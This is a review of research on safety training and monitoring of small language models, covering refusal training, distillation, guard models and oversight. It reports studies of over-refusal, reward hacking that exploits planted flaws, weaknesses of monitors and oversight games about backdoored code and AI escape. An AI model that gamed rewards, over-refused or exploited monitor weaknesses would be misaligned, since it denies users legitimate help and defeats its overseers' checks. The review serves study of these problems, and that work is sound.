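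The claim that Constitutional AI needs a large model comes mainly from a replication with Llama 3-8B. In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) taught the model to follow instructions, then had it criticise and revise its answers to harmful prompts. Zhang trained it on 10,000 of these revisions, had GPT-4o choose between pairs of the retrained model's answers, and used about 5,000 of the choices for preference training.

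The final model gave harmful answers to 42% of a set of harmful prompts, down from 71%. Its score on a conversation test fell from 6.05 to 5.46. Most of that drop came in the second turn of each conversation, where the score fell from 5.28 to 4.28.

Some of the model's answers also ended by repeating the same polite closing over and over. Zhang calls this model collapse and traces it to the revisions, many of which contained strings of repeated emojis. Zhang concludes that self-improvement is an emergent ability and that Anthropic's 52B model avoided the problem because it had greater capacity.

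The experiment can't establish this, because Zhang did not train a larger model on the same data. A larger model might have copied the emojis too, and Zhang suggests cleaning the revisions before training. Anthropic's 52B models also picked up stock phrases when trained for too long, such as telling users "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most harmful prompts. Some of the lost helpfulness could be due to Zhang's main training data, which consisted only of revised answers to harmful questions, whereas Anthropic mixed in helpful answers to preserve helpfulness. GPT-4o chose between answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether an 8B model could have done this itself.

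Chacón Menke and Tan (2025) compared four models of 7B to 9B parameters in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* They first removed the models' tendency to refuse, so that any improvement would come from self-critique. Each model then answered 90 harmful prompts, criticised its answers and rewrote them, without further training.

Llama 3.1-8B and a version of it distilled from DeepSeek-R1 improved most. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B often failed to detect that their answers were harmful, and some of their critiques suggested ways to improve a harmful answer. Llama 3.1 detected the harm more often but added warnings instead of removing the harmful content.

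Size doesn't explain this, since Gemma was the largest of the four. Model family is a better explanation, but removing refusals also damaged some models more than others. On a test of everyday moral judgements, Qwen's score fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and it almost always said nothing was wrong. The Llama-based models each lost less than one percentage point.

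That damage could explain Qwen's failure but explains Gemma's less well. Gemma lost only 2 points on the moral test and still scored 71.8%, well above Llama 3.1's 59.4%. Gemma and Qwen also still did fairly well on multiple-choice safety questions. They seem to have kept much of their knowledge of what is harmful but failed to apply it when writing a critique, so different prompts might have helped.

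### Training on refusals written under instruction

A developer can also skip the critique and tell the model directly to refuse. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) did this in *THINKSAFE* with reasoning models, which can become less safe as they learn to reason. They told each model that a prompt was harmful and that it should refuse, then recorded its reasoning and answer. They also collected its normal answers to harmless prompts. A guard model, a classifier trained to spot unsafe text, removed unsafe answers. They then fine-tuned each model on its remaining answers, leaving out the instruction to refuse.

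The advantage of self-written refusals is that learning them should change the model less. If p is the model's usual distribution of answers to a prompt and r is a distribution of safe answers to train on, then

KL(r ‖ p) = −log a + KL(r ‖ p⁺)

KL measures how far one distribution is from another, a is the chance that the model's usual answer is safe, and p⁺ is the model's usual distribution restricted to safe answers. The KL between safe training data and the model's usual distribution is at least −log a, and it is larger when the data differs from the model's own safe answers.

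Suppose a model gives one safe answer with probability 0.15 and another with probability 0.05, so a, the total probability of a safe answer, is 0.2. Training on both in their usual proportions gives a KL divergence from the original model of log 5, or 1.61. Training only on the second, because a teacher prefers it, gives log 20, or 3.00. An instruction to refuse also shifts the proportions somewhat, so training on refusals written under instruction changes the model slightly more than the smallest possible change. A small change in the distribution does not guarantee that the model keeps its abilities.

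The table shows results for seven models. The first pair of columns gives the share of harmful prompts that each model answered harmfully on HarmBench, a standard test. The second pair gives the share of harmless prompts it refused, and the third pair gives its average score on maths and science.

| Model | Harmful answers, before / after | Harmless refused, before / after | Reasoning, before / after |
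|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 68.4% / 40.4% | 5.2% / 6.4% | 45.0 / 44.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 52.7% / 28.7% | 1.2% / 2.0% | 64.9 / 64.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 38.2% / 9.6% | 0.8% / 2.8% | 74.5 / 77.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.1% / 9.1% | 0.4% / 1.2% | 76.1 / 78.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 67.3% / 53.0% | 0.0% / 1.2% | 53.8 / 57.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 57.0% / 40.2% | 1.2% / 0.4% | 69.2 / 69.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 52.3% / 27.1% | 0.4% / 1.6% | 67.7 / 67.6 |

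Every model, including the smallest, learned to refuse more, and hardly any became noticeably worse at reasoning or at answering harmless prompts. In Qwen3, the rate of harmful answers fell by 24 to 29 percentage points at every size. Because the larger models started with lower rates, the method removed about three quarters of their harmful answers but less than half of those from the 0.6B and 1.7B models. The 7B DeepSeek model ended with the same rate as Qwen3-0.6B, so a model's earlier training can matter as much as its size.

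These safety scores may be somewhat inflated, because the guard model that filtered the training data also graded the final answers. A model could have learned to avoid what that particular guard model flags.

Qwen3-0.6B's one-point loss in reasoning was also avoidable, despite the model's small size. When Lee and colleagues added a penalty for changing its answers to harmless prompts, the model became safer and its reasoning score rose to 45.5, slightly above its starting score. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 45.7, but made the model less safe than ThinkSafe did and took about seven times as long.

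Refusals that contained no reasoning worked much worse. Lee and colleagues compared ThinkSafe with a method that trains models on ready-made refusals preceded by a fixed line of thought. Trained this way, Qwen3-0.6B refused 83.6% of harmless prompts but still gave harmful answers to 43.9% of the HarmBench prompts. Larger Qwen3 models refused fewer harmless prompts (61.6% at 1.7B, 32.0% at 4B and 37.6% at 8B).

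In the DeepSeek models, over-refusal rose with size instead, from 8.4% at 1.5B to 43.6% at 7B and 50.0% at 8B. The 1.5B model had barely learned to refuse (its rate of harmful answers fell only from 67.3% to 66.1%), so its low over-refusal rate is not a success.

ThinkSafe depends on the model already having some ability to recognise harm, which Lee and colleagues warn that base models without safety training may lack. The instruction to refuse also matters. In a version without it, they sampled five answers to each prompt and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. A prompt that the model answers safely half the time passes this test only 3% of the time, so the training data mostly covers prompts the model already handles well. This version brought no improvement on Qwen3-8B.

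In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) strengthened existing refusals with only 100 harmful prompts. They found a direction in a model's internal activity that separates harmful from harmless requests. Adding this direction produced a copy of the model that refused everything. They then identified the 50 tokens whose probabilities rose most consistently in the copy, such as "illegal" and "harmful". They had the original model answer the harmful prompts and moved its probabilities for just those tokens towards the copy's.

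| Model | Harmful answers, before / after | General ability, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3% / 4.1% | 63.6 / 62.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.9% / 0.9% | 71.7 / 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6% / 1.5% | 68.9 / 69.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% / 3.5% | 63.6 / 63.2 |

The gains varied more with model family than with size, since both Qwen models improved more than either Llama model. But Li, An and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher for the Qwen models, which may explain some of the difference. All four models already refused most harmful requests before training, so the results show that small models can get better at refusing but don't show whether they can learn to refuse from scratch. The tests also left out harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, an important omission when the teacher refuses everything.

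An unsuitable training method can do a lot of damage at any of these sizes. W-DOOR, one of the competing methods, lowered the general ability score from 63.6 to 34.0 in the 3B Llama model and from 63.6 to 37.8 in the 8B one.

### Training on a teacher's answers

Small students often learn less from strong teachers than from weak ones, a problem that self-generated data avoids. Li and colleagues call this the small model learnability gap. In their maths experiments, students of up to 1.5B parameters did better with a 3B teacher than with a 72B one. Students of 3B and above did better with the 72B teacher, although the 3B Qwen student gained only 0.3 points from it.

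The gap was generally larger for base models than for models that had already learned to follow instructions. Training on long solutions or a large teacher's answers mainly changed how often the students used stylistic words such as "wait" and "but", which may explain how a small student can sound like its teacher without reasoning like it. Combining the two teachers' answers worked best, as did combining long and short solutions. The 3B Qwen student averaged 45.8 after learning from both teachers, compared with 39.7 and 39.4 after learning from each one alone.

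The comparisons in *THINKSAFE* provide a similar test with refusals, which those experiments did not involve. SafeChain uses reasoning and answers from the 685B DeepSeek-R1, and STAR-1 uses 1,000 selected examples from a large teacher. The table shows how each kind of training changed the Qwen3 models' reasoning scores.

| Model | Own refusals (ThinkSafe) | Teacher data (SafeChain) | Teacher data (STAR-1) |
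|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | −1.0 | −5.1 | −3.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −0.5 | −3.9 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | +2.7 | −0.5 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | +2.3 | +2.6 | +2.5 |

The source of the data made almost no difference at 8B, but at 0.6B, training on teacher data reduced reasoning ability three to five times as much as training on the model's own refusals. This fits the capacity argument, as do Canale's results for Qwen3-0.6B. The DeepSeek models do not follow this pattern: the 8B model lost more than 3 points with either kind of teacher data, while the 1.5B model lost 0.2 points with SafeChain and 1.6 with STAR-1.

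A mismatch in style between teacher and student seems to do more damage than a large difference in ability. Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B write refusals for each other. The Qwen model's reasoning score fell by 22.6 points after it trained on the other model's data, although its teacher was slightly smaller. STAR-1's training text was also much less predictable to Qwen3-1.7B than the ThinkSafe text it had generated itself. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options at each token, was 7.35 for STAR-1's text and 1.55 for ThinkSafe's.

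### Losing refusals a model already had

A student that answers harmful requests after training may never have learned to refuse them, or it may have lost the ability during training. Telling which requires its score before training. The 1.5B DeepSeek model trained on ready-made refusals did not learn to refuse. Larger Qwen3 models lost some of their existing ability to refuse when trained on SafeChain. On one set of harmful prompts, the rate of harmful answers rose from 4.5% to 39.0% for the 8B model and from 8.3% to 41.2% for the 4B model. The 0.6B model's rate rose only from 66.5% to 72.8%, because it refused few of the prompts before training.

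The same thing can happen when the teacher is much safer than the student. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, trained three students on answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. On a separate test, o1-mini answered 3.1% of prompts harmfully, and all three students answered harmfully more often after the training than before it.

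| Student | Before | After all of the teacher's answers | After simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Repeated runs with different random seeds confirmed the increases for Gemma and Qwen, but Llama's could be due to chance. Gemma-2-2B, the smallest student, got worse by far the most, and its size may have contributed. Having more than 10B parameters did not prevent losses, though. Gemma-3-12B got worse by 6.8 points, Llama-2-13B by 8.4 and Qwen3-14B by only 0.9. Full training of Gemma-2-2B gave nearly the same result (19.8%), so low-rank adapters were not the cause.

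The teacher's more elaborate answers seem to have caused much of the decline in safety. About a third of them were what Zhang and colleagues call boundary examples, which discuss a sensitive subject without crossing into unsafe content. A student may learn from these to engage with such subjects without learning where to stop. When trained on simple refusals alone, both 8B students became safer than they were before training, and Gemma's decline in safety shrank by more than half. Training on fewer examples may also have helped, since keeping only simple refusals removed over 40% of the data.

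Scores on school maths fell by 5 to 8 points in all three students, and stayed well below their starting level even without the boundary examples, when the training data contained only simple refusals. The 8B Llama model lost as much as the 2B Gemma model, so the loss did not clearly depend on size.

Students can also become less likely to refuse harmful requests when the training data contains nothing harmful. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) trained students with 2B and 3B parameters to follow ordinary instructions, using a teacher with 7B to 9B parameters from the same family. They formatted the training examples either with the special markers that divide a chat into turns or as plain text. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each student answered on the test where its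 refusals fell most.

| Student | Before | Trained with chat markers | Trained on plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.2% | 39.8% | 29.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.0% | 51.4% | 19.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.7% | 30.8% | 17.8% |

Students trained on plain text were safer than those trained with chat markers, but they improved less at following instructions. All the tests used chat markers, as developers normally do. A likely explanation for the difference in safety is that training with chat markers overwrites the behaviour attached to that format, while training on plain text leaves more of it intact.

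The loss did not always require a teacher. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, with chat markers but no teacher, produced rates of 53.2% for Gemma and 31.9% for Qwen on the same tests, slightly higher than with the teacher. For Llama it produced 22.5%, well below the 39.8% after distillation. Budathoki and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to the student's format. But when the student saw chat markers and the teacher did not, Gemma's rate was only 18.3%, so its large loss under distillation required both models to see them.

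These results show that a small model may fail to refuse because of its latest training rather than an inability to learn. They don't show that small models forget refusals more easily than larger ones, since every student had 3B parameters or fewer. Mixing refusals into ordinary training data is one obvious precaution, although the Arabic experiments show that the proportion of refusals has to be chosen carefully.

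### Incoherent answers and misleading safety scores

Small models produce more nonsense than large ones, especially after narrow fine-tuning or in languages they know poorly, and this can distort safety scores. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o label each response safe, unsafe or invalid (unnatural or irrelevant text). Their headline rate is the share of all responses labelled unsafe, so an invalid response lowers it just as a refusal does.

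Suppose a model receives 100 harmful prompts and produces 60 incoherent responses, 30 refusals and 10 harmful answers, for a harmful rate of 10%. Another model gives 85 refusals and 15 harmful answers, for a rate of 15%. The first model has a lower overall rate, but 25% of its coherent responses are harmful, compared with 15% for the second.

Before distillation, 87% of Qwen3-8B's Swahili responses were invalid. Training reduced that share by about a tenth, and harmful answers increased by a similar amount. The model had become better at writing Swahili, which explains some of its apparent loss of safety. A small model that improves in the same way could appear to have forgotten how to refuse, even if it had never learned to.

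Automatic graders can also mistake harmless responses for unsafe ones. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned models of 1B to 8B parameters on several harmless tasks. After learning to answer science questions with a single letter, Qwen models often responded to harmful requests with a single letter too. The grader, Llama Guard 3, classed many of these harmless responses as unsafe. The measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27.0% to 48.7% in the 4B model and from 6.8% to 35.8% in the 8B model.

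Vishnubhotla and colleagues also compared two measures on models that had learned to follow general instructions. One grader judged whether a response was harmful, and the other judged whether it complied with the request. The two measures agreed more closely in larger models. In the 1B Llama model they often moved in opposite directions. Over five rounds of training, harmfulness fell while compliance rose overall, so the training appeared to make the model safer by the first measure and less safe by the second.

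Vishnubhotla and colleagues suspect that less coherent responses from small models confuse the graders. The measures may also disagree when the graders are right, because a vague or incompetent answer can comply with a request without containing anything dangerous. Such a model is less harmful only because it is less capable, and it could become more harmful if later training improves its abilities. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring coherence alongside safety.

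ThinkSafe's 0.6B result is probably not due to incoherent output, since the model kept nearly all of its reasoning ability and still answered most harmless prompts. When a study reports only that a very small model gives fewer harmful answers, the model could be refusing harmful requests more reliably, refusing everything or producing incoherent text.

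## Small models as safety classifiers and monitors

A model can be too small to refuse harmful requests reliably and still be good at recognising them. After ThinkSafe training, Qwen3-0.6B gave harmful answers to 40% of the prompts in HarmBench. Alibaba turned the same model into a guard model, which only labels text, and it scored 98.7 out of 100 at recognising HarmBench prompts as harmful. Guard models of this size are the strongest evidence against a general size threshold for safety behaviour. Monitoring another model's reasoning or actions is often harder than labelling prompts, because the monitor may have to understand the work to see what is wrong with it.

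### Guard models of different sizes

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes guards with 0.6B, 4B and 8B parameters. The team fine-tuned Qwen3 chat models on 1.19 million prompts and answers, using larger Qwen models to label much of the data. The table gives F1 scores out of 100. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged texts that are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful texts that the guard flags:

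F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Test | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts | 88.1 | 89.3 | 90.0 |
| English answers | 82.0 | 83.7 | 83.9 |
| Chinese prompts | 80.8 | 84.6 | 85.1 |
| Chinese answers | 84.9 | 87.3 | 87.1 |
| Prompts in many languages | 74.8 | 81.6 | 85.0 |
| Answers in many languages | 74.2 | 78.1 | 77.6 |

The smallest guard is within 2 points of the largest on English prompts but 10 points behind on prompts in many languages. In strict mode, which counts "controversial" texts as unsafe, the score rose from 90.2 at 0.6B to 92.1 at 8B on English prompts, and from 75.7 to 88.4 on Arabic ones. About 5% of the training examples were in Arabic, so a lack of examples probably doesn't fully explain the gap. The small model may have learned too little Arabic in pretraining, which would fit the prerequisite argument.

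These averages are too high for guards of every size, because the team used the better of the strict and loose modes for each test. When either mode is used for all the tests, the 0.6B guard averages about 84.7 on English prompts. This is lower than the scores of two 7B guards from other developers (85.8 and 87.0), which it appears to beat when the better mode is chosen for each test. The gap between the 0.6B and 8B guards stays below 2 points.

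Training can matter more than size. *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) taught Llama models to write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. GPT-4o first wrote reasoning that led to the known label for each of about 127,000 examples. The Llama models learned to reproduce this reasoning, then had preference training on examples they judged correctly only some of the time. GuardReasoner's scores are averages over recognising harmful prompts, harmful answers and refusals.

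| Training | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 74.7 | 72.7 | 67.5 |
| Labels and reasoning | 81.0 | 81.9 | 83.3 |
| Labels and reasoning, then preference training | 82.0 | 82.6 | 84.0 |

The 8B model's score with labels only is suspiciously low, since it reached 78.9 when trained on just one of the four datasets. Even 78.9 is lower than the 1B model's score after learning to reason. Reasoning makes the 1B guard take about three times as long per text. The 1B guard also scored higher than GPT-4o, but the comparison is unfair because GPT-4o declined to judge 37% of the texts on average, and Liu and colleagues counted each of these cases as a verdict of "harmful" or "refusal".

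*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent comparison of 18 guards, tested on prompts, on the reasoning that models wrote before answering, and on the final answers. Three large models voted on the correct labels. Each cell gives the smaller guard's F1 score, followed by the larger one's.

| Guards | Prompts | Reasoning | Final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard, 0.6B / 8B | 88.2 / 88.3 | 76.6 / 84.3 | 81.7 / 86.1 |
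| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B / 8B | 85.5 / 88.4 | 71.8 / 75.7 | 81.5 / 83.6 |
| PolyGuard, 0.5B / 8B | 83.5 / 91.2 | 65.9 / 82.6 | 68.7 / 84.2 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B / 8B | 48.4 / 73.1 | 52.9 / 63.1 | 51.0 / 66.0 |
| ShieldGemma, 2B / 9B | 49.4 / 60.5 | 53.9 / 59.0 | 50.4 / 57.9 |

The effect of size on scores for prompts ranges from almost nothing in YuFeng-XGuard to 25 points in Llama Guard 3. Three guards of about 0.5B do this job well, so testing only Llama Guard 3 could wrongly suggest that a 1B model is too small for it. The 0.6B YuFeng-XGuard also beat the 12B Llama Guard 4 by more than 18 points on all three kinds of text. In the multilingual tests in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), it averaged 83.6, compared with 63.3 for Llama Guard 4 and 88.4 for the 8B YuFeng-XGuard.

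In the three families with good small guards, size matters most for judging whether a model's written reasoning is harmful. This reasoning is long and informal, and it can be harmful even when the final answer is not. In one example, a model was asked how to get mace past airport security. In its reasoning, the model described ways to hide the mace, but it then refused to answer. Some guards score poorly on reasoning. About 46% of the reasoning in the test was unsafe, so a guard that flagged all of it would score 63, the same as the 8B Llama Guard 3 and 3 points less than the 0.5B PolyGuard.

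Guard models of any size can fail on an unfamiliar format. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on logs of AI agents using tools. Qwen3Guard scored only 9.8 at 0.6B and 8.3 at 4B, and the 8B Llama Guard 3 scored 7.3. The researchers then presented 1,000 safety cases in several formats each, including conversations, logs of a single agent and logs of several agents working together. They trained Qwen3Guard on the resulting 8,500 or so examples and rewarded it for representing different versions of the same case in similar ways.

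| Test | 0.6B, before | 0.6B, after | 4B, after | 8B, after | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent logs | 9.8 | 66.4 | 67.1 | 66.8 | 66.5 |
| Agents breaking a written policy | 4.3 | 64.8 | 65.8 | 65.8 | 81.8 |
| Interactions judged by a custom policy | 56.7 | 74.9 | 74.7 | 75.0 | 76.9 |

Training raised the 0.6B guard's score on agent logs by 57 points, and an 8B guard with the same training scored less than half a point higher. Scores in the mid-60s still leave plenty of room for error, since flagging everything scores 67 on a test in which half the items are unsafe. But any size threshold for learning this task from these examples is probably below 0.6B. The smallest guard also retained its earlier training, as its scores on eight older tests of prompts and answers fell by only 0.35 points on average.

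### Why a single narrow objective is easier

A model trained as a guard does not need to keep its other abilities. Most of Canale's smallest models failed because they lost general knowledge while learning to give safer answers. The same loss could go unnoticed in a guard, which is not asked to solve maths problems or hold a conversation. If the capacity argument is right, a small model should therefore be easier to train as a guard than as a safer assistant.

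Classifying harmful text is also easier than self-checking, because the text's subject and wording often reveal the harm. A model that checks its own answer has to find a fault in reasoning it has just produced, often with the same gaps in knowledge that caused the fault. Labelled examples of harmful text are also plentiful. Qwen3Guard learned from more than a thousand times as many examples as Sadasivan's 0.6B model, which learned to sound careful without being careful. A guard outputs only a short label, so it has little opportunity to sound careful while judging badly.

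The narrow objective becomes a problem when developers use a guard to train an assistant. The Qwen team used reinforcement learning to reward Qwen3-4B whenever the 4B guard judged its output safe. According to a much larger model, the share of safe responses (without extended reasoning) rose from 47.5% to 99.7%, but the refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. When the team added a score for helpfulness and a penalty for refusing, 86.5% of responses were safe and the refusal rate fell to 5.3%. The guard worked as intended in both cases, but training a useful assistant also required rewards for qualities the guard does not judge.

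### Monitors that have to understand the work

In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) compared monitors of 7B, 14B and 72B parameters at detecting reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its reward instead of doing the task. They planted two flaws when training models on maths problems. One put the correct answer at the start of the question, disguised as a problem number. The other made the scoring program accept any negative number, as in one of Anwar and colleagues' experiments. Eight models learned to cheat, four with each flaw.

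To find out which answers depended on cheating, Wang and colleagues gave the models a false hint or scored their answers without the flaw. Qwen2.5 monitors then classified each solution as genuine or not, based on the models' reasoning.

Larger monitors did better against all eight models, but the 72B monitor was not much better than the 14B one. Cheating was also harder to detect in stronger models, whose reasoning was more convincing. In a related test, the 72B monitor detected cheating mostly through logical errors. A weak model often makes such errors when it justifies a copied answer, while a stronger one can write a plausible derivation. The largest monitor was much larger than the models it monitored, so a small monitor checking a far stronger model would presumably do worse.

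Cheating is hard to detect partly because a model's written reasoning can leave it out. When the hint was a calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12, a 7B model had to write out some of the working to use it. The 72B monitor caught this cheating more easily than the copying of a plain answer. Even a larger monitor can't detect cheating that leaves no sign in the text, which is one reason to train models to make their reasoning readable.

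### Oversight across a gap in ability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how an overseer's chance of success changes with its own ability and its opponent's. They used Elo scores, the rating system from chess, in which

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's score − overseer's score) / 400))

The overseer wins half the time against an opponent with the same rating, 24% of the time against one rated 200 points higher, and 9% of the time against one rated 400 points higher.

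Each model has a separate score for general ability, g, taken from a public ranking of chatbots. Engels and colleagues propose that skill at a particular game stays flat until g reaches some minimum g₁, then rises in a straight line, and levels off at g₂:

skill = s₁ + α × (g − g₁), for g between g₁ and g₂

Here s₁ is the skill of a model too weak to play properly, and α is how much skill each point of general ability adds. The minimum g₁ is a capability threshold. Such a threshold appeared in a simple counting game for which models wrote programs, but the evidence is less clear in the four games that represent oversight. In Mafia, for example, skill rose roughly in a straight line with general ability.

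| Game | The overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success against an opponent 400 points stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the secret killer in a group discussion | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden malicious function in a program | Both sides improve, opponents faster | 10.0% |
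| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | Overseers improve, opponents do not | 9.4% |

The result for debate looks best, but a judge who picked a side at random would be right 50% of the time. The other estimates are low, but they extend the fitted lines to gaps that may lie outside the tested range. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest opponents won little more than half of their games against the weakest overseers. Stronger opponents did better mainly because their malicious programs worked more often. They were no better at hiding what a working program did. The 10% estimate therefore seems to depend on opponents continuing to improve beyond the models tested.

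These estimates also cover oversight in several steps, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Splitting the gap in ability this way helps only when the game favours the overseer at equal ability. Suppose the final opponent is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game for both sides. If overseers and opponents of equal ability are evenly matched, a single step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps of 200 points succeed 6% of the time. If overseers instead have a 400-point advantage at equal ability, one step succeeds 50% of the time and two steps 58%.

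Engels and colleagues note that two 2024 studies, *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that weak judges can become more accurate when stronger models debate in front of them. In Engels and colleagues' own tests, better judges did better on three of four sets of questions, and results on the fourth were mostly flat. Debate would offer little protection if the two debaters cooperated to mislead the judge, because the design assumes that they oppose each other.

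Google's *RLAIF* (2023) had three sizes of the PaLM 2 model pick the better of two summaries. The smallest agreed with human choices 62.7% of the time, the middle one 73.8% and the largest 78.0%. Guessing would give 50%, so the smallest model was a weak judge, though better than chance. Training has improved small guards a lot since then, so these percentages are a poor guide to what small judges can do now.

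### A possible size limit for acting on advice

Khan and Khan's Cognitive Companion monitors an agent for signs that it is repeating itself, drifting off the subject or stuck. Every two steps, it reads the agent's recent work and adds advice if it detects a problem. With Gemma 4 E4B, it reduced repetition by 52% to 62% on tasks prone to loops, such as discussing the liar paradox, but the average improvement in quality over six tasks of different kinds was close to zero.

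Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B showed no improvement in quality on any of three tasks, although the companion intervened about once per run. Khan and Khan suggest that models below 3B may struggle to act on advice. The result is weak evidence for such a threshold. The same model served as both agent and companion, so the advice may have been poor. Khan and Khan did not test the 1B agent with advice from a much larger companion, which would help to separate the two explanations. The quality measure for the small models also depended mainly on response length, and a change of exactly zero for both models suggests that it could not detect small improvements.

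### When misbehaviour is rare

Suppose one action in 10,000 is bad, and a monitor catches 80% of bad actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of good ones. Over a million actions, the monitor would produce the following results.

| | Number of actions | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Good | 999,900 | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Someone has to look through 10,079 alarms to find 80 bad actions, so fewer than 1% of the alarms are real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.008%.

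This problem can be easy to miss on standard tests, because harmful items usually make up a large share of them. On a test in which half the actions were bad, the same monitor would have an F1 score of 88, about as good as the best small guards achieve on prompts. On the million actions above, its F1 score would be less than 2. A developer therefore cannot use a guard's published score to predict the number of false alarms unless harmful items are about as common in use as in the test. When misbehaviour is rare, the false-alarm rate matters far more than a point or two of F1.

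The rate of bad actions is also uncertain and may differ between tasks. If one action in 100 were bad, the same monitor would catch 8,000 bad actions and raise 9,900 false alarms, which might be manageable. A small monitor could be adequate for filtering requests to a public chatbot, where harmful prompts may be fairly common, but produce too many false alarms when monitoring an agent that almost always behaves well.

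### Small trusted models

Developers may choose a small monitor not only for its low cost but also because they consider it too weak to deceive them, even if its training went wrong. A strong model might be able to deceive them, for instance by deliberately ignoring another model's misbehaviour. Developers can therefore use the small model as a trusted monitor for a stronger model that they do not trust.

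A small monitor is trusted because it is weak, but that weakness also limits what it can check. It may lack the skill to notice a subtle flaw in a program, just as it lacks the skill to plan to hide one. The problem grows if the watched models improve while the monitor has to stay below a fixed level of ability. In the Elo formula, the chance of winning depends on the gap between the two scores, so an overseer whose skill stays the same loses more often as its opponent gets better.

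The conflict is less severe if the ability to check and the ability to deceive can develop separately. Guard models give some reason to think they can, since narrow training made a 0.6B model about as good as GPT-5.2 at judging agent logs without giving it GPT-5.2's general abilities. It is less clear that narrow training would work for checking a difficult proof or a large program, where the monitor needs much of the knowledge needed to produce it.

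Parameter count is also a poor test of whether a model is weak enough to trust. VibeThinker-3B matches a 671B model on a hard mathematics contest, and a future 3B model might be capable of deception that a larger model from a few years earlier could not manage. Developers who rely on a monitor being weak need to test the relevant abilities directly, and test them again when they replace or retrain the monitor.

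### Narrower questions, escalation and internal signals

Asking a small monitor an easier question than "Is this model cheating?" can make it more useful. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a model worked out an answer of 22 and then submitted −22 because negative numbers always passed. A monitor could notice that the submitted answer contradicts the reasoning by comparing the two numbers, without solving the problem.

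Specialised guards can do well on the narrow question they were trained for and badly on other tests. *UniGuard* reports that the 4B model PolicyGuard scored 87.6 at detecting when agents broke a written policy, higher than GPT-5.2's 81.8, but only 7.1 on general agent logs. When Pham and colleagues added similar policy examples to the training data for their own 0.6B guard, its score on the policy test rose from 64.8 to 70.3, but its scores on the other two tests rose by less than half a point. Developers can ask narrow questions only about problems they have thought of, so a set of specialised monitors may miss a new kind of cheating.

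A small monitor can also read every action and send the ones it flags to a larger model. In the example of a million actions, the larger model would read only about 1% of them. If it confirmed 90% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones, 72 bad actions and about 100 false alarms would remain, few enough for people to review. But both models may flag the same harmless actions. If the larger model confirmed 20% of the false alarms, about 2,000 would remain.

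The larger model also never sees the 20 bad actions that the small one missed. The small monitor should therefore use a low threshold for flagging, even though this gives the larger model more to check. If developers don't trust the only model strong enough to check the flagged actions, people have to make the final decisions, and the monitor can usefully flag only as many actions as they can review.

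A monitor can instead decide only the cases it is confident about. Pham and colleagues trained their 0.6B guard to match its confidence to how reliably it judged other versions of the same case, penalising overconfidence more than underconfidence. They then let it decide only cases above a confidence cut-off. On agent logs, it decided 73% of cases and had an F1 score of 75.0 on them, compared with 66.4 on all cases. Without the confidence training, the guard decided only 34% of cases but scored 87.5 on them.

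The confidence training made the cut-off work more as intended, since Pham and colleagues had set it so that the guard would decide at least 80% of cases on similar data. This does not show that the trained guard was better at telling its right decisions from its wrong ones. The untrained guard may have scored higher only because it kept the easiest third of the cases. A fair comparison would have both guards decide the same share of cases. This matters for any system of this kind, because small models often have weak confidence signals and may hand off the wrong cases.

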